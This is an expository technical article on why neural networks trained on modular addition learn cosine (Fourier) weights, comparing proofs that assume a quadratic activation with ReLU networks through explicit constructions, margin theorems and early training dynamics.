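# Quadratic and ReLU activations in proofs that networks learn Fourier features for modular addition

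## The task, the network and the two activations

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracting p if the total reaches p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The task is small enough to check in full, and neural networks that learn it repeatedly end up with weights that follow cosine curves. Several groups have proved theorems about why. Most of the proofs assume that each hidden unit squares its input. The networks in which people first found the cosines instead used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proofs alone do not establish whether the theorems also explain the ReLU networks.

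### The task and the network

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses p = 23 in its experiments. For this p, the right answer for the pair (17, 9) is 3, because 17 + 9 = 26 and 26 − 23 = 3. There are 23² = 529 pairs, each with exactly one right answer and no noise. Most papers on the subject take p to be an odd prime, which keeps the algebra simple.

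The network has one hidden layer. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 at the position of that number. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a list of weights just looks up one entry of the list. So a hidden neuron has a weight vector u for the first number and a weight vector v for the second, and it adds u[a] to v[b]. It then applies a fixed function σ, the activation, and multiplies the result by an output weight w[c] for every possible answer c. Summing over all neurons m gives the score of answer c:

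f(a, b)[c] = Σₘ wₘ[c] · σ(uₘ[a] + vₘ[b])

The network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has no bias terms (constants added before the activation), and the two numbers can interact only through σ. Without σ, every score would be a quantity that depends on a plus another that depends on b, and no choice of weights would get all the pairs right.

He and colleagues use the same weight vector for both numbers, so u = v. These tied input weights guarantee that (17, 9) and (9, 17) get the same scores. Two earlier papers, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), give each number its own vector, so their input weights are untied. For p = 23, an untied neuron has 69 weights and a tied one has 46. The choice mostly affects how much there is to keep track of, since an untied neuron has two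 input phases instead of one.

### Waves in the weights

A weight vector is a list of p numbers. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list as a constant plus a sum of cosines:

u[j] = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2

The frequency k counts how many full waves fit into the p positions. The magnitude αₖ is the height of the wave at that frequency, and the phase φₖ is its sideways shift. Both come from the complex number û(k) = Σⱼ u[j] · exp(−2πijk/p), where the i in the exponent is the square root of −1. The magnitude is 2/p times the length of û(k), and the phase is the angle of û(k).

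The frequencies stop at (p − 1)/2 because, on whole numbers, a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values as a wave of frequency k with the sign of its phase flipped. For p = 23, that leaves 11 frequencies. Their 11 magnitudes and 11 phases, plus one constant, make 23 numbers, as many as in the original list, so the transform loses no information.

A random weight vector has some magnitude at every frequency. A single-frequency neuron has it all at one. With ω = 2πk/p, its weights are

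u[a] = α cos(ωa + φ₁), v[b] = α′ cos(ωb + φ₂), w[c] = β cos(ωc + ψ)

Phase alignment is the further condition that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, ψ = φ₁ + φ₂. With tied input weights there is only one input phase φ, so the condition becomes ψ = 2φ.

The condition comes from the identity cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B). If the activation multiplies the two input waves together, the product contains a wave in a + b with phase φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying that wave by an output wave of the same phase gives a term proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), by the same identity. The phases cancel in this term, and it is largest exactly when c is the right answer. A different output phase would shift the peak away from the right answer.

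The right answer's lead over the wrong ones can be small, though. For p = 23 and k = 1, the cosine is 1 at the right answer and 0.96 at the answers on either side. A network that relied on one frequency would have to compute everything else almost exactly, which is one reason to expect a working solution to use several.

### The square and ReLU

The square activation is σ(x) = x². It supplies the product u[a]v[b] directly, because (u[a] + v[b])² = u[a]² + 2u[a]v[b] + v[b]². The two squared terms are unwanted but manageable, since squares and products of cosines are sums of a few cosines. A proof can therefore track every term explicitly, which makes the square attractive for theory.

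ReLU, σ(x) = max(x, 0), consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. It has no finite expansion like the one above. Applying ReLU to a smooth wave produces a wave with corners, and describing corners takes many cosines at whole-number multiples of the original frequency, called harmonics. In modular addition, one takes harmonics modulo p and then folds them back into the range up to (p − 1)/2. For p = 23 and a neuron of frequency 9, twice the frequency is 18, which folds to 23 − 18 = 5, and three times the frequency is 27, which reduces to 27 − 23 = 4. Harmonics can therefore land anywhere in the range, above or below the original frequency.

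Any function splits into an even part, which stays the same when its input changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign along with the input. For ReLU the split is

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

ReLU's odd part, x/2, is linear, and its even part, |x|/2, contains the kink. The square, x², has no odd part. Both |x|/2 and x² are zero at zero and rise symmetrically on either side, which is an informal reason to substitute one for the other, provided that something removes x/2. The resemblance is only in shape, since x² is flat near zero while |x|/2 comes to a point, and x² grows much faster far from zero.

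For some inputs, a neuron contributes to the scores with the square but not with ReLU. An example is a tied neuron with frequency 1, phase zero and magnitude 1, with p = 23. Its input weight is −0.068 at 17 and −0.776 at 9, so for the pair (17, 9) the activation receives −0.844. The square returns 0.712 and ReLU returns 0. With the square and the aligned output phase of zero, the neuron adds 0.486 to the score of the right answer, 3, and 0.712 to the score of answer 0. With ReLU it adds nothing to any score. Even with the square, this neuron alone gives the wrong answer, so the network must combine many neurons to solve the task.

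The activations also differ in how a neuron's output scales with its weights. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ³ with the square and by λ² with ReLU; the exponent is called the homogeneity degree. With the square, two factors of λ come from squaring the activation's input and one from the output weight. Doubling every weight in the network therefore multiplies the scores by eight with the square and by four with ReLU.

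The degree matters when we compare solutions by how clearly they favour the right answer. The margin on an input pair is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one, so a network with a positive margin on every pair makes no mistakes. The average margin is the score of the right answer minus the mean score over all answers, averaged over all input pairs, and it can be positive even when the network gets some pairs wrong. Enlarging the weights can raise a positive margin, so a fair comparison has to fix the total weight size. The natural measure of that size depends on the degree, as *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) points out, so changing the activation also changes the measure.

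The papers repeatedly use two training losses, cross-entropy and squared loss. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Squared loss is the squared distance between the list of scores and a target list with 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Gromov trains mainly with squared loss, while He and colleagues use cross-entropy, so the activation is not the only difference between their networks.

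### How the question arose

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could fit their training examples of modular arithmetic perfectly and only much later begin to answer unseen examples correctly, which they called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, and it computed with sines and cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. Eight places away from the right answer, for example, the cosine of frequency 14 is still 0.998, but the cosine of frequency 35 is −0.990, so their sum has no false peak there. Later proofs about where these waves come from mostly replace ReLU with a square.

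Results from the transformer give some support for the swap. For 433 of the 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues could explain over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output with a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. This is strong evidence that these ReLU neurons behave roughly like quadratic ones, but a transformer also has attention, which can itself multiply functions of the two inputs. Two of the four attention heads in this transformer did approximately that. The two-layer network defined above has no attention, so ReLU has to produce the whole interaction.

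Gromov published explicit weights for a network with quadratic activation in the same month, January 2023. He also reported that the weights work with other activations, including ReLU, though a ReLU network needs more neurons to reach full accuracy. He supported this with experiments and said he had no analytic proof. Later that year, Morwani and colleagues proved that, with quadratic activation, the solutions with the largest margin consist of single-frequency neurons. In an essay for a general audience, they explained that the weight vectors in their ReLU networks "aren't quite pure sinusoids", and that quadratic activation made the pattern much cleaner and easier to analyse. So they chose it partly because it removed an irregularity that a theory of ReLU networks would have to account for. In their paper's discussion, they limit the proof to quadratic activation and leave the transfer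 to other architectures to experiment.

Later theoretical work has mostly kept the quadratic activation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), by Kunin and colleagues, assumes it for modular addition. A paper by He and colleagues uses ReLU in its main experiments but the quadratic activation in most of its mathematics. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes the cosine solution as exact for quadratic activations.

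Work on ReLU itself has increased only recently. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) asks whether training must drive a single ReLU neuron to one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers how a network with aligned cosine weights can do modular addition under ReLU.

Three features of the quadratic theory need testing on ReLU:

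- **Phase alignment.** Under a square the output phase of a neuron settles at the sum of its input phases. For ReLU one wants to know whether trained neurons satisfy the same equation, and whether anything in the training process pushes them towards it.
- **Harmonic leakage.** This is weight or gradient energy at harmonics of a neuron's main frequency. The kink gives a reason to expect some. How much there is, at which harmonics, and in the input or the output weights, is a matter for calculation and measurement.
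- **Agreement with the closed-form quadratic solution**, meaning the explicit cosine weights with aligned phases that solve the task under a square. One can ask whether those weights still work when the activation is ReLU, and also whether training a ReLU network leads to them.

The answer to one of these questions need not determine the answers to the others. A ReLU neuron could have perfectly aligned phases at its main frequency and still have substantial energy at the harmonics. Trained weights could be very close to the closed-form solution even if training reached them by a route that the quadratic proofs do not describe.

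## Explicit weights that solve the task with a square activation

With a square activation, one can write down weights that solve modular addition without training a network. Gromov's published construction gives each hidden neuron a single frequency, aligns its output phase with its input phases, and uses enough neurons that everything except the right answer averages out. The proof needs little more than school trigonometry and shows exactly what the square contributes. According to *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, nobody has a comparable explicit solution for trained ReLU networks.

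### Nine waves from one neuron

Take one untied neuron of frequency k with all its magnitudes equal to 1. Write A = ωa + φ₁ and B = ωb + φ₂ for the angles of its two input waves, and C = ωc + ψ for the angle of its output wave, with ω = 2πk/p as before. The activation returns

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The last two terms come from the cross term 2 cos A cos B. The others come from cos² A and cos² B, because cos² A = ½ + ½ cos 2A. The output weight multiplies the sum by cos C, which turns the constant 1 into cos C and splits each of the four cosines into two. The neuron therefore adds nine waves to the score of answer c.

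Phase alignment sets ψ = φ₁ + φ₂. Each wave then has a fixed amplitude and a leftover phase that is a combination of the input phases. The last column gives this leftover phase for tied input weights, where φ₁ = φ₂ = φ.

| Wave in | Height | Leftover phase, untied | Leftover phase, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ | 4φ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ₂ | −2φ |
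| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ | 2φ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ₁ − φ₂ | 0 |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ₂ − φ₁ | 0 |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ₁ + φ₂ | 4φ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ₁ + 3φ₂ | 4φ |
| c | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ | 2φ |

Only the wave in the first row helps, because it peaks at the right answer whatever the neuron's phases are. The wave in the bottom row is twice as high and depends on neither input, so a single neuron can easily give a wrong answer a higher score than the right one.

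### Untied weights: one wave survives

Gromov removes the other eight waves by drawing φ₁ and φ₂ independently and uniformly around the circle for every neuron. In the untied column, every row except the first then has a uniformly random leftover phase. When many neurons add up, the waves with random phases partly cancel, while the first row always adds. For the same weights, *To grok or not to grok* (2023) also argues that the other terms vanish as the network gets wider, because only the wanted term has no phase.

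The cancellation is only approximate at any finite width. With random phases, the eight unwanted waves of one neuron have a typical combined size of about 1, while the wanted wave has size ½. With N neurons, the wanted part at the right answer grows to N/2, while the unwanted part grows only to about √N. For a hundred neurons, the wanted part is 50 and the unwanted part about 10; for ten thousand, they are 5,000 and about 100. A hundred neurons may still be too few when p is large, because the output for the right answer has to exceed the largest of the p − 1 outputs for wrong answers.

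What remains is a sum of cosines over the frequencies. For any whole number z,

cos(2πz/p) + cos(4πz/p) + … + cos((p − 1)πz/p) = (p − 1)/2 if p divides z, and −½ otherwise

This is because the p angles 2πkz/p, for k from 0 to p − 1, are all equivalent to zero when z is a multiple of p and are otherwise spread evenly around the circle, so their cosines sum to p or to 0. Removing the k = 0 term subtracts 1. The remaining terms come in pairs, k and p − k, with equal cosines, so the sum above is half of what remains. With z = a + b − c, the sum takes one value when c = a + b modulo p and a single lower value for every other c. With n neurons at each frequency and perfect cancellation, the right answer scores n(p − 1)/4 and every wrong answer scores −n/4, so the margin is np/4.

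The indicator is sharp because the waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the right answer. In Gromov's construction, adding neurons beyond one per frequency adds copies of the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

Carefully chosen phases require fewer neurons than random ones. Morwani and colleagues describe an untied network with aligned phases in which every wrong answer gets exactly the same score. It uses 4(p − 1) neurons, or eight per frequency, which is 88 for p = 23. They call it a special case of Gromov's scheme. Gromov also found that trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than his random-phase formula does. He attributes this to the optimizer adjusting individual phases.

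The same construction can compute f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p. The first layer only looks up a value for each input number, so it is enough to replace cos(ωa + φ₁) with cos(ωf₁(a) + φ₁), and likewise for b. Gromov's example a² + b² works with full accuracy. For (a + b)², the output layer has to undo the squaring, and since a square has two roots modulo p, the formula gets only about half the pairs right. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) supplied one, along with a formula for sums of many terms.

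### Tied weights: two false peaks

Tying the input weights removes a freedom that the random-phase argument needs. With φ₁ = φ₂ the phases of the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c cancel, just as the phase of the wanted wave does. No amount of averaging over φ can remove them. Three waves survive, and they combine into one product:

½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(ω(2b − c)) = cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

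The right-hand side is the wanted wave multiplied by a squared cosine, which depends on the difference between the two inputs. For some pairs, this factor is close to zero at a given frequency. For the pair (17, 9) with p = 23, the difference is 8, and the factor is 0.98 at frequency 3 but only 0.005 at frequency 10, so the neurons of frequency 10 contribute almost nothing for this pair.

On the left-hand side, summing over all the frequencies turns each of the three cosines into an indicator. One gives a peak at c = a + b, and the other two give spurious peaks, half as high, at c = 2a and c = 2b.

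He and colleagues state the exact result as Proposition 4.2. They assume single-frequency neurons with aligned phases, plus three conditions that they call full diversification:

- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 has the same number n of neurons.
- The product s = α²β of squared input magnitude and output magnitude is the same for all neurons.
- Within each frequency, the numbers exp(2iφ) sum to zero over the neurons, and so do the numbers exp(4iφ).

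(The printed definition has αβ² in the second condition and puts the sum inside the exponential in the third. The proof needs the forms above.) Under these conditions the score of answer c is

f(a, b)[c] = (sn/2) · { −1 + (p/2) · [c = a + b] + (p/4) · [c = 2a] + (p/4) · [c = 2b] }

where a square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 if not.

For the pair (17, 9) with p = 23, the spurious peaks are at 2 · 17 − 23 = 11 and 2 · 9 = 18. The expression in curly brackets equals −1 + 11.5 = 10.5 for the right answer, 3, −1 + 5.75 = 4.75 for both 11 and 18, and −1 for the other twenty answers. With five neurons per frequency and s = 1, the scores are 26.25 for the right answer, 11.875 for both 11 and 18, and −2.5 for the rest.

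The spurious peaks never cause a wrong answer. When a and b differ and p is odd, a + b, 2a and 2b are all different modulo p, and the correct answer has a margin of snp/8. This is half the margin of the untied network, so tying reduces confidence but not accuracy. When a = b, which is true for 23 of the 529 pairs, all three peaks are at the correct answer and the margin quadruples to snp/2.

Cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as accuracy. He et al. show that, once the scores are converted to probabilities, the total error on any pair is at most p · exp(−snp/8), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the weights grow.

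### How few neurons are enough

Proposition 4.2 replaces the random phases with a much weaker requirement. In the tied column of the table, no choice of phases removes the two waves behind the spurious peaks. Each of the other six unwanted waves has a leftover phase of 2φ or 4φ, up to sign. To remove these six, the phases only have to cancel after doubling and after quadrupling, so they don't need to look random or fill the circle.

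Five equally spaced phases, φ = 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, remove the six waves exactly. Doubling them gives 0°, 144°, 288°, 72° and 216°, which are the same five directions in another order, and they sum to zero. Quadrupling also just reorders them. With five neurons per frequency, a network of 55 neurons therefore satisfies the proposition for p = 23. Three equally spaced phases also work, which reduces the network to 33 neurons. Four fail because quadrupling 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives 0° every time, so the waves with leftover phase 4φ add up instead of cancelling. The square keeps the list of waves short because its expansion stops at cos 2A, cos 2B and the two cross terms, so no higher multiples of φ appear.

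Extending the earlier example of a tied neuron with frequency 1 and phase zero shows the cancellation. On the pair (17, 9), that neuron alone gave 0.712 to answer 0 and only 0.486 to the right answer, 3. Adding two more neurons of frequency 1, with phases of 120° and 240° and output phases aligned, changes the totals to 0.433 for answer 0 and 0.635 for answer 3. The next highest totals are 0.611, for answers 2 and 4.

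Those three neurons get all 529 pairs right. After the six waves cancel, the score is three times the squared-cosine factor times cos(2π(a + b − c)/23). The factor is never zero when p is odd, so the correct answer always has the highest score. But for inputs that differ by 11 or 12, it leads the next-highest score by only about 0.0005, and any small error in the weights would put a wrong answer ahead.

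Using many frequencies increases the margin. Suppose we have 33 neurons with s = 1. If all of them use frequency 1 with evenly spaced phases, the smallest lead across the 529 pairs is about 0.006. If three neurons use each of the 11 frequencies, the smallest lead is 3 · 23/8 = 8.625, more than a thousand times larger.

### Taking away frequencies and phases

He and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind with weights set by the formula and measured the cross-entropy loss. They describe every network as having 128 neurons and s = 1. The loss averaged 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

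The paper does not name the activation used in this experiment, which matters because its trained networks use ReLU. The reported loss is consistent with a square activation. Dividing 128 neurons among 11 frequencies gives about 11.6 per frequency, and Proposition 4.2 then predicts a loss of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the reported value.

The single-frequency figure also fits the square activation, but only if the remaining frequency kept its original 11 or 12 neurons. The formula then gives a loss of 1.64, while ReLU would give about 2.2. If all 128 neurons had moved to that frequency, the loss under the square would have been about 0.55. The reported spread of 0.02 between frequencies is also about what a difference between 11 and 12 neurons would produce. With equal numbers of neurons and exact cancellation, every frequency would give the same loss. It seems that the networks with fewer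 frequencies also had fewer neurons, so the neuron budget was not constant. A constant budget would not reverse the result, since 0.55 is still far larger than 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵, but some of the improvement as frequencies are added probably comes from the extra neurons.

The other half of the ablation keeps all the frequencies but spreads the phases evenly over only part of the circle. The middle column below, calculated from the third diversification condition, gives the share of the 2φ waves that remains when phases fill that range densely.

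| Range of phases | 2φ waves left over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 76% | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 23% | 2.00 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 to 1.2π | 16% | 1.19 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 to 1.6π | 19% | 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 to 2π | 0% | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A loss of 4.82 is worse than the ln 23 ≈ 3.14 that the network would get by giving all 23 answers equal probability. Because the phases are bunched together, the 2φ waves keep most of their amplitude and raise the scores of answers unrelated to a + b, so the network gives high probability to wrong answers.

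The losses do not fall steadily as the range widens, since 1.6π does worse than 1.2π. But ranking the ranges by loss gives the same order as ranking them by leftover share. This supports the proposition's account, in which what matters is how fully the doubled and quadrupled phases cancel, not how much of the circle the phases cover. On this account, phases spread evenly over exactly half the circle should do as well as phases spread over all of it, because doubling them covers the whole circle. He and colleagues did not test that range.

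### A solution without waves

A network with the square activation can also solve the task without waves. Morwani and colleagues give a second explicit solution, a lookup table that uses two neurons for each input pair. For the pair (17, 9), the first neuron has a weight of 1 at 17 for the first number, a weight of 1 at 9 for the second number, and an output weight of ¼ at answer 3. All its other weights are zero. The second neuron is the same except that its weight for 9 and its output weight are negative.

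On the input (17, 9), the first neuron contributes (1 + 1)²/4 = 1 to the score for answer 3, and the second contributes −(1 − 1)²/4 = 0. If an input matches only one of the two numbers, the contributions are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If it matches neither, both neurons contribute 0. The pair therefore adds 1 to the score for answer 3 on (17, 9) and 0 on every other input. Using one such pair for every input takes 2p² neurons, or 1,058 for p = 23, and produces scores of exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

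Like Gromov's network, this one relies on the square through the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. But each of its weight vectors has a single non-zero entry, so its Fourier transform has the same magnitude at every frequency, the opposite of a single-frequency neuron. The construction is also not specific to addition, since changing the output weights would make it reproduce any table of answers, including a random one. If we built it only from the pairs in a training set, it would fit all of them and return zero for every unseen pair.

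Both solutions get every pair right, so accuracy cannot explain why trained networks contain waves rather than lookup tables. The wave solution uses 33 tied neurons and the lookup table uses 1,058, but a wide network has room for either. Morwani and colleagues argue that training avoids the lookup table because its margin is smaller for the same total weight size.

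## Theorems that training with a polynomial activation selects Fourier features

Researchers have tried to explain in two ways why training produces cosine networks rather than lookup tables. One is to prove that cosines give a finished network the largest margin for a fixed total weight size. The other is to follow the weights through early training and prove that one frequency outgrows the rest inside each neuron. Both rest on the same short calculation of a single neuron's average margin.

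### The average margin of a single neuron

For an untied neuron with any weight vectors u, v and w, adding a constant to every entry of w shifts all the scores for a given input equally and changes no margin, so we can assume that the entries of w sum to zero. The neuron's average margin is then the mean of (u[a] + v[b])² · w[a + b] over all p² pairs (a, b).

Expanding the square gives three terms. The first, u[a]² · w[a + b], sums to zero over all values of b for any fixed a, because a + b takes each possible answer once and the entries of w add up to zero. The term with v[b]² vanishes for the same reason, which leaves only the cross term, 2 · u[a] · v[b] · w[a + b].

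Now write each vector as a sum of cosines. The product of a cosine in a, a cosine in b and a cosine in a + b averages to zero unless all three have the same frequency. The average margin is therefore

½ · Σₖ αₖ · α′ₖ · βₖ · cos(φ₁ₖ + φ₂ₖ − ψₖ)

where αₖ, α′ₖ and βₖ are the magnitudes of u, v and w at frequency k, and φ₁ₖ, φ₂ₖ and ψₖ are their phases. Morwani and colleagues derive this formula in slightly different notation. Each frequency has its own term, and no term mixes two frequencies. The phases matter only through the difference between φ₁ₖ + φ₂ₖ and ψₖ, so phase alignment makes every term as large as its magnitudes allow.

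The activation has to be a polynomial whose degree matches the number of inputs. With a cube in place of the square, the terms that remain after averaging are 3u[a]²v[b]w[a + b] and 3u[a]v[b]²w[a + b]. Squaring a cosine of frequency k gives a constant plus a cosine of frequency 2k, so for p > 3 a neuron whose three weight vectors all have frequency k has an average margin of zero. A neuron whose weight vector for the first number has frequency k, and whose other two have frequency 2k, can have a positive average margin. The best neurons under a cube would therefore not be single-frequency neurons. ReLU also mixes a frequency with its harmonics, and averaging does not leave a short list of terms.

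### Networks with the largest margin

Morwani and colleagues measure total weight size with the L(2,3) norm. They compute the Euclidean length of each neuron's vector of 3p weights, cube these lengths, add them up, and take the cube root of the sum.

Their Theorem 7 concerns networks with the square activation, norm 1 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The largest margin such a network can have on the full set of pairs is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)), which is 0.00258 for p = 23. In any network that reaches this margin, every neuron with non-zero weights is a single-frequency neuron with aligned phases and the same magnitude in all three weight vectors, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

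This is hard to prove because a network's margin depends on its worst pair and, for that pair, on the highest-scoring wrong answer, neither of which can be computed neuron by neuron. The average margin is easier to handle because it is a sum over neurons. When multiplied by p/(p − 1), which takes the right answer out of the mean, it is also at least as large as the worst-case margin. The proof therefore starts by finding the neurons with the largest average margin for their length.

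For a single neuron, the formula above reduces this to choosing how to divide the neuron's squared length among frequencies. Changing the phases doesn't change the squared length, so the best neuron aligns them. Within a frequency, the product of three magnitudes is largest when they are equal. A frequency that gets a share z of the squared length then contributes in proportion to z^(3/2), which favours putting it all at one frequency. An even split over two frequencies gives 0.71 times the contribution of a single frequency, and an even split over all 11 frequencies for p = 23 gives 0.30 times.

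The next step is to show that a network of such neurons can have equal margins everywhere, as the untied network with eight neurons per frequency does. Its smallest margin therefore equals its average margin, and no network of norm 1 can have a larger smallest margin. Any other norm-1 network that matches it must also reach the maximum average margin, so it can contain only optimal neurons.

Equal margins also explain why every frequency appears. If all the wrong answers have the same score for every input pair (a, b), the scores consist of a part that doesn't depend on c plus a spike at c = a + b. The spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. With the square activation, a neuron of frequency k can contribute to the spike only at frequency k, so the network needs neurons of every frequency. ReLU would need a different argument here too, since a ReLU neuron also contributes at harmonics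 of its frequency.

The 3 in the norm is the homogeneity degree, so scaling a neuron's weights by λ multiplies both its contribution to the margin and its share of the norm budget by λ³. The average margin therefore stays the same however the budget is divided among optimal neurons. The proof uses this freedom to build a network whose margins are all equal.

With the ordinary L2 norm, which adds squared lengths, a neuron's contribution would grow only as λ². Splitting the same total squared length evenly between two optimal neurons would then reduce the average margin to 71% of what one neuron achieves. A network with a single neuron would therefore have the largest average margin, but it can't have equal margins on every pair. A ReLU neuron has degree 2, so the matching norm is L2, which ordinary weight decay penalizes.

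The theorem also implies that the lookup table has a smaller margin than the cosine network, because the table's flat Fourier spectrum makes the least efficient use of a neuron's length. If we scale the table for p = 23 as favourably as possible and give it norm 1, its margin is 0.00073, less than a third of the cosine network's. The ratio of the cosine network's margin to the table's grows roughly as the square root of p.

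So far this result only describes which networks are best. Morwani and colleagues connect it to training with a theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019), which applies when the loss is cross-entropy plus a small multiple of a power of the norm. As the multiple shrinks to zero, the margin of the network that minimizes this loss, once the network is rescaled to norm 1, approaches the largest possible value. But the theorem is about the global minimum, which gradient descent might never reach. For homogeneous networks trained without a penalty, the general results that Morwani and colleagues cite guarantee only a stationary point of the margin problem.

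The theory is better for networks that are homogeneous of degree 2. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved that infinitely wide networks of this kind reach the global maximum from suitable starting weights. The theory for two-layer ReLU networks, which have this degree, therefore mainly lacks a description of the maximum.

Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem with p = 71 and 500 neurons, more than the 280 it requires. They ran 40,000 steps of gradient descent on all the pairs with an L(2,3) penalty of 10⁻⁴, and doubled the learning rate ten times during training because the gradients become tiny once the network is accurate. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Almost all the Fourier energy of each neuron's input weights ended up at one frequency, and the neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies. Gradient descent therefore found the predicted kind of solution in this experiment,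 although the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. Both the theorem and the experiment use every pair for training, so neither is evidence about how a network answers pairs it has not seen.

### More inputs and higher degrees

The same argument works for other tasks if the degree of the activation changes with the number of inputs. In the sparse parity problem, the answer is the product of d chosen entries from a list of 1s and −1s. Morwani and colleagues solve it with the activation xᵈ and the L(2,d+1) norm. Expanding the dth power gives one term that contains all d relevant entries, and every other term averages to zero.

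*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does this for modular addition of d numbers. Each number has its own weight vector, and the activation is again xᵈ. In the expansion of (u₁[a₁] + … + u_d[a_d])ᵈ, the product of all d weights appears d! times. Any term that lacks one of the numbers vanishes, because varying that number runs the output weights through all their values. The rest of the proof follows the two-number case.

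Their theorem requires 2^(2d − 2) · (p − 1) neurons, so every additional number multiplies the width by four, though they say that this bound may not be the tightest possible. The largest L(2,d+1) margin is

2 · d! / ((2d + 2)^((d + 1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((d − 1)/2))

which for d = 2 is the value that Morwani and colleagues found. Every neuron again has a single frequency, and phase alignment now means that the output phase equals the sum of all d input phases.

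Li and colleagues checked this with four numbers and p = 47. They used 2,944 neurons, the width in the theorem, and trained on half of the roughly 4.9 million possible inputs. The trained weights were close to pure cosines, and the neurons covered all 23 frequencies almost evenly. The theorem assumes training on every possible input, as in the two-number experiment with p = 71, but the cosine pattern appeared here without it.

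These proofs use a polynomial activation for two reasons. The link between training and margin maximization requires a homogeneous network, and applying a polynomial to cosines gives products that expand easily into sums. ReLU is also homogeneous, so only the second reason favors a polynomial over ReLU.

### Building exact solutions out of partial ones

With squared loss, one can directly study which weights bring the loss to zero. *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) does this for the square activation and what He and colleagues describe as a modified squared loss.

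With the square, every score is a sum over neurons of products of three weights. In Fourier terms, the loss then depends on the weights only through sums such as

R(i, j, k) = Σₘ ûₘ(i) · v̂ₘ(j) · ŵₘ(k)

and similar sums in which the same input vector appears twice. In a network with zero loss, some of these sums have particular non-zero values and the unwanted contributions cancel.

Combining groups of neurons changes their sums in simple ways. Placing two groups side by side adds their sums. One can also take every pair of neurons, one from each group, and multiply their Fourier coefficients to form a new neuron. Each sum for the resulting group is the product of the corresponding sums for the original two. If one unwanted sum is zero in the first group and a different one is zero in the second, both are zero in the new group. One can therefore build an exact solution from groups that each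 solve part of the problem.

The tied construction gives a small example, because it needs phases that cancel both after doubling and after quadrupling. Two neurons with phases 0° and 90° cancel only after doubling, when their phases become 0° and 180°. Two neurons with phases 0° and 45° cancel only after quadrupling. Multiplying Fourier coefficients adds phases, so the product of the two groups has phases 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, which meet both conditions. Four phases spaced evenly around the whole circle do not.

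Tian reports that around 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found matched the theoretical constructions exactly. This is good evidence about which solutions quadratic networks reach, but it doesn't explain how training reaches them, and He and colleagues describe Tian's account of how the frequencies evolve as heuristic. The construction also has no direct ReLU counterpart, because with ReLU the scores are not polynomials in the weights, so no list of product sums determines the loss.

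### The first stage of training

He et al. analyse the training trajectory of tied networks whose weights start very small. They use cross-entropy loss over all p² input pairs and treat training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

When the weights are tiny, all the scores are close to zero and each answer gets a probability of about 1/p. First-order approximations of the exponential and the logarithm then turn the cross-entropy into a constant minus p² times the average margin. Reducing the loss at this stage is therefore the same as increasing the average margin, with no norm penalty. The same formula appears in both the margin proofs and the training proofs.

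Because the average margin is a sum over neurons, no neuron affects another during this stage. With the square it is also a sum over frequencies, so within a neuron no frequency affects another. For one frequency, let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment between the input and output phases. The gradient of the average margin gives

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

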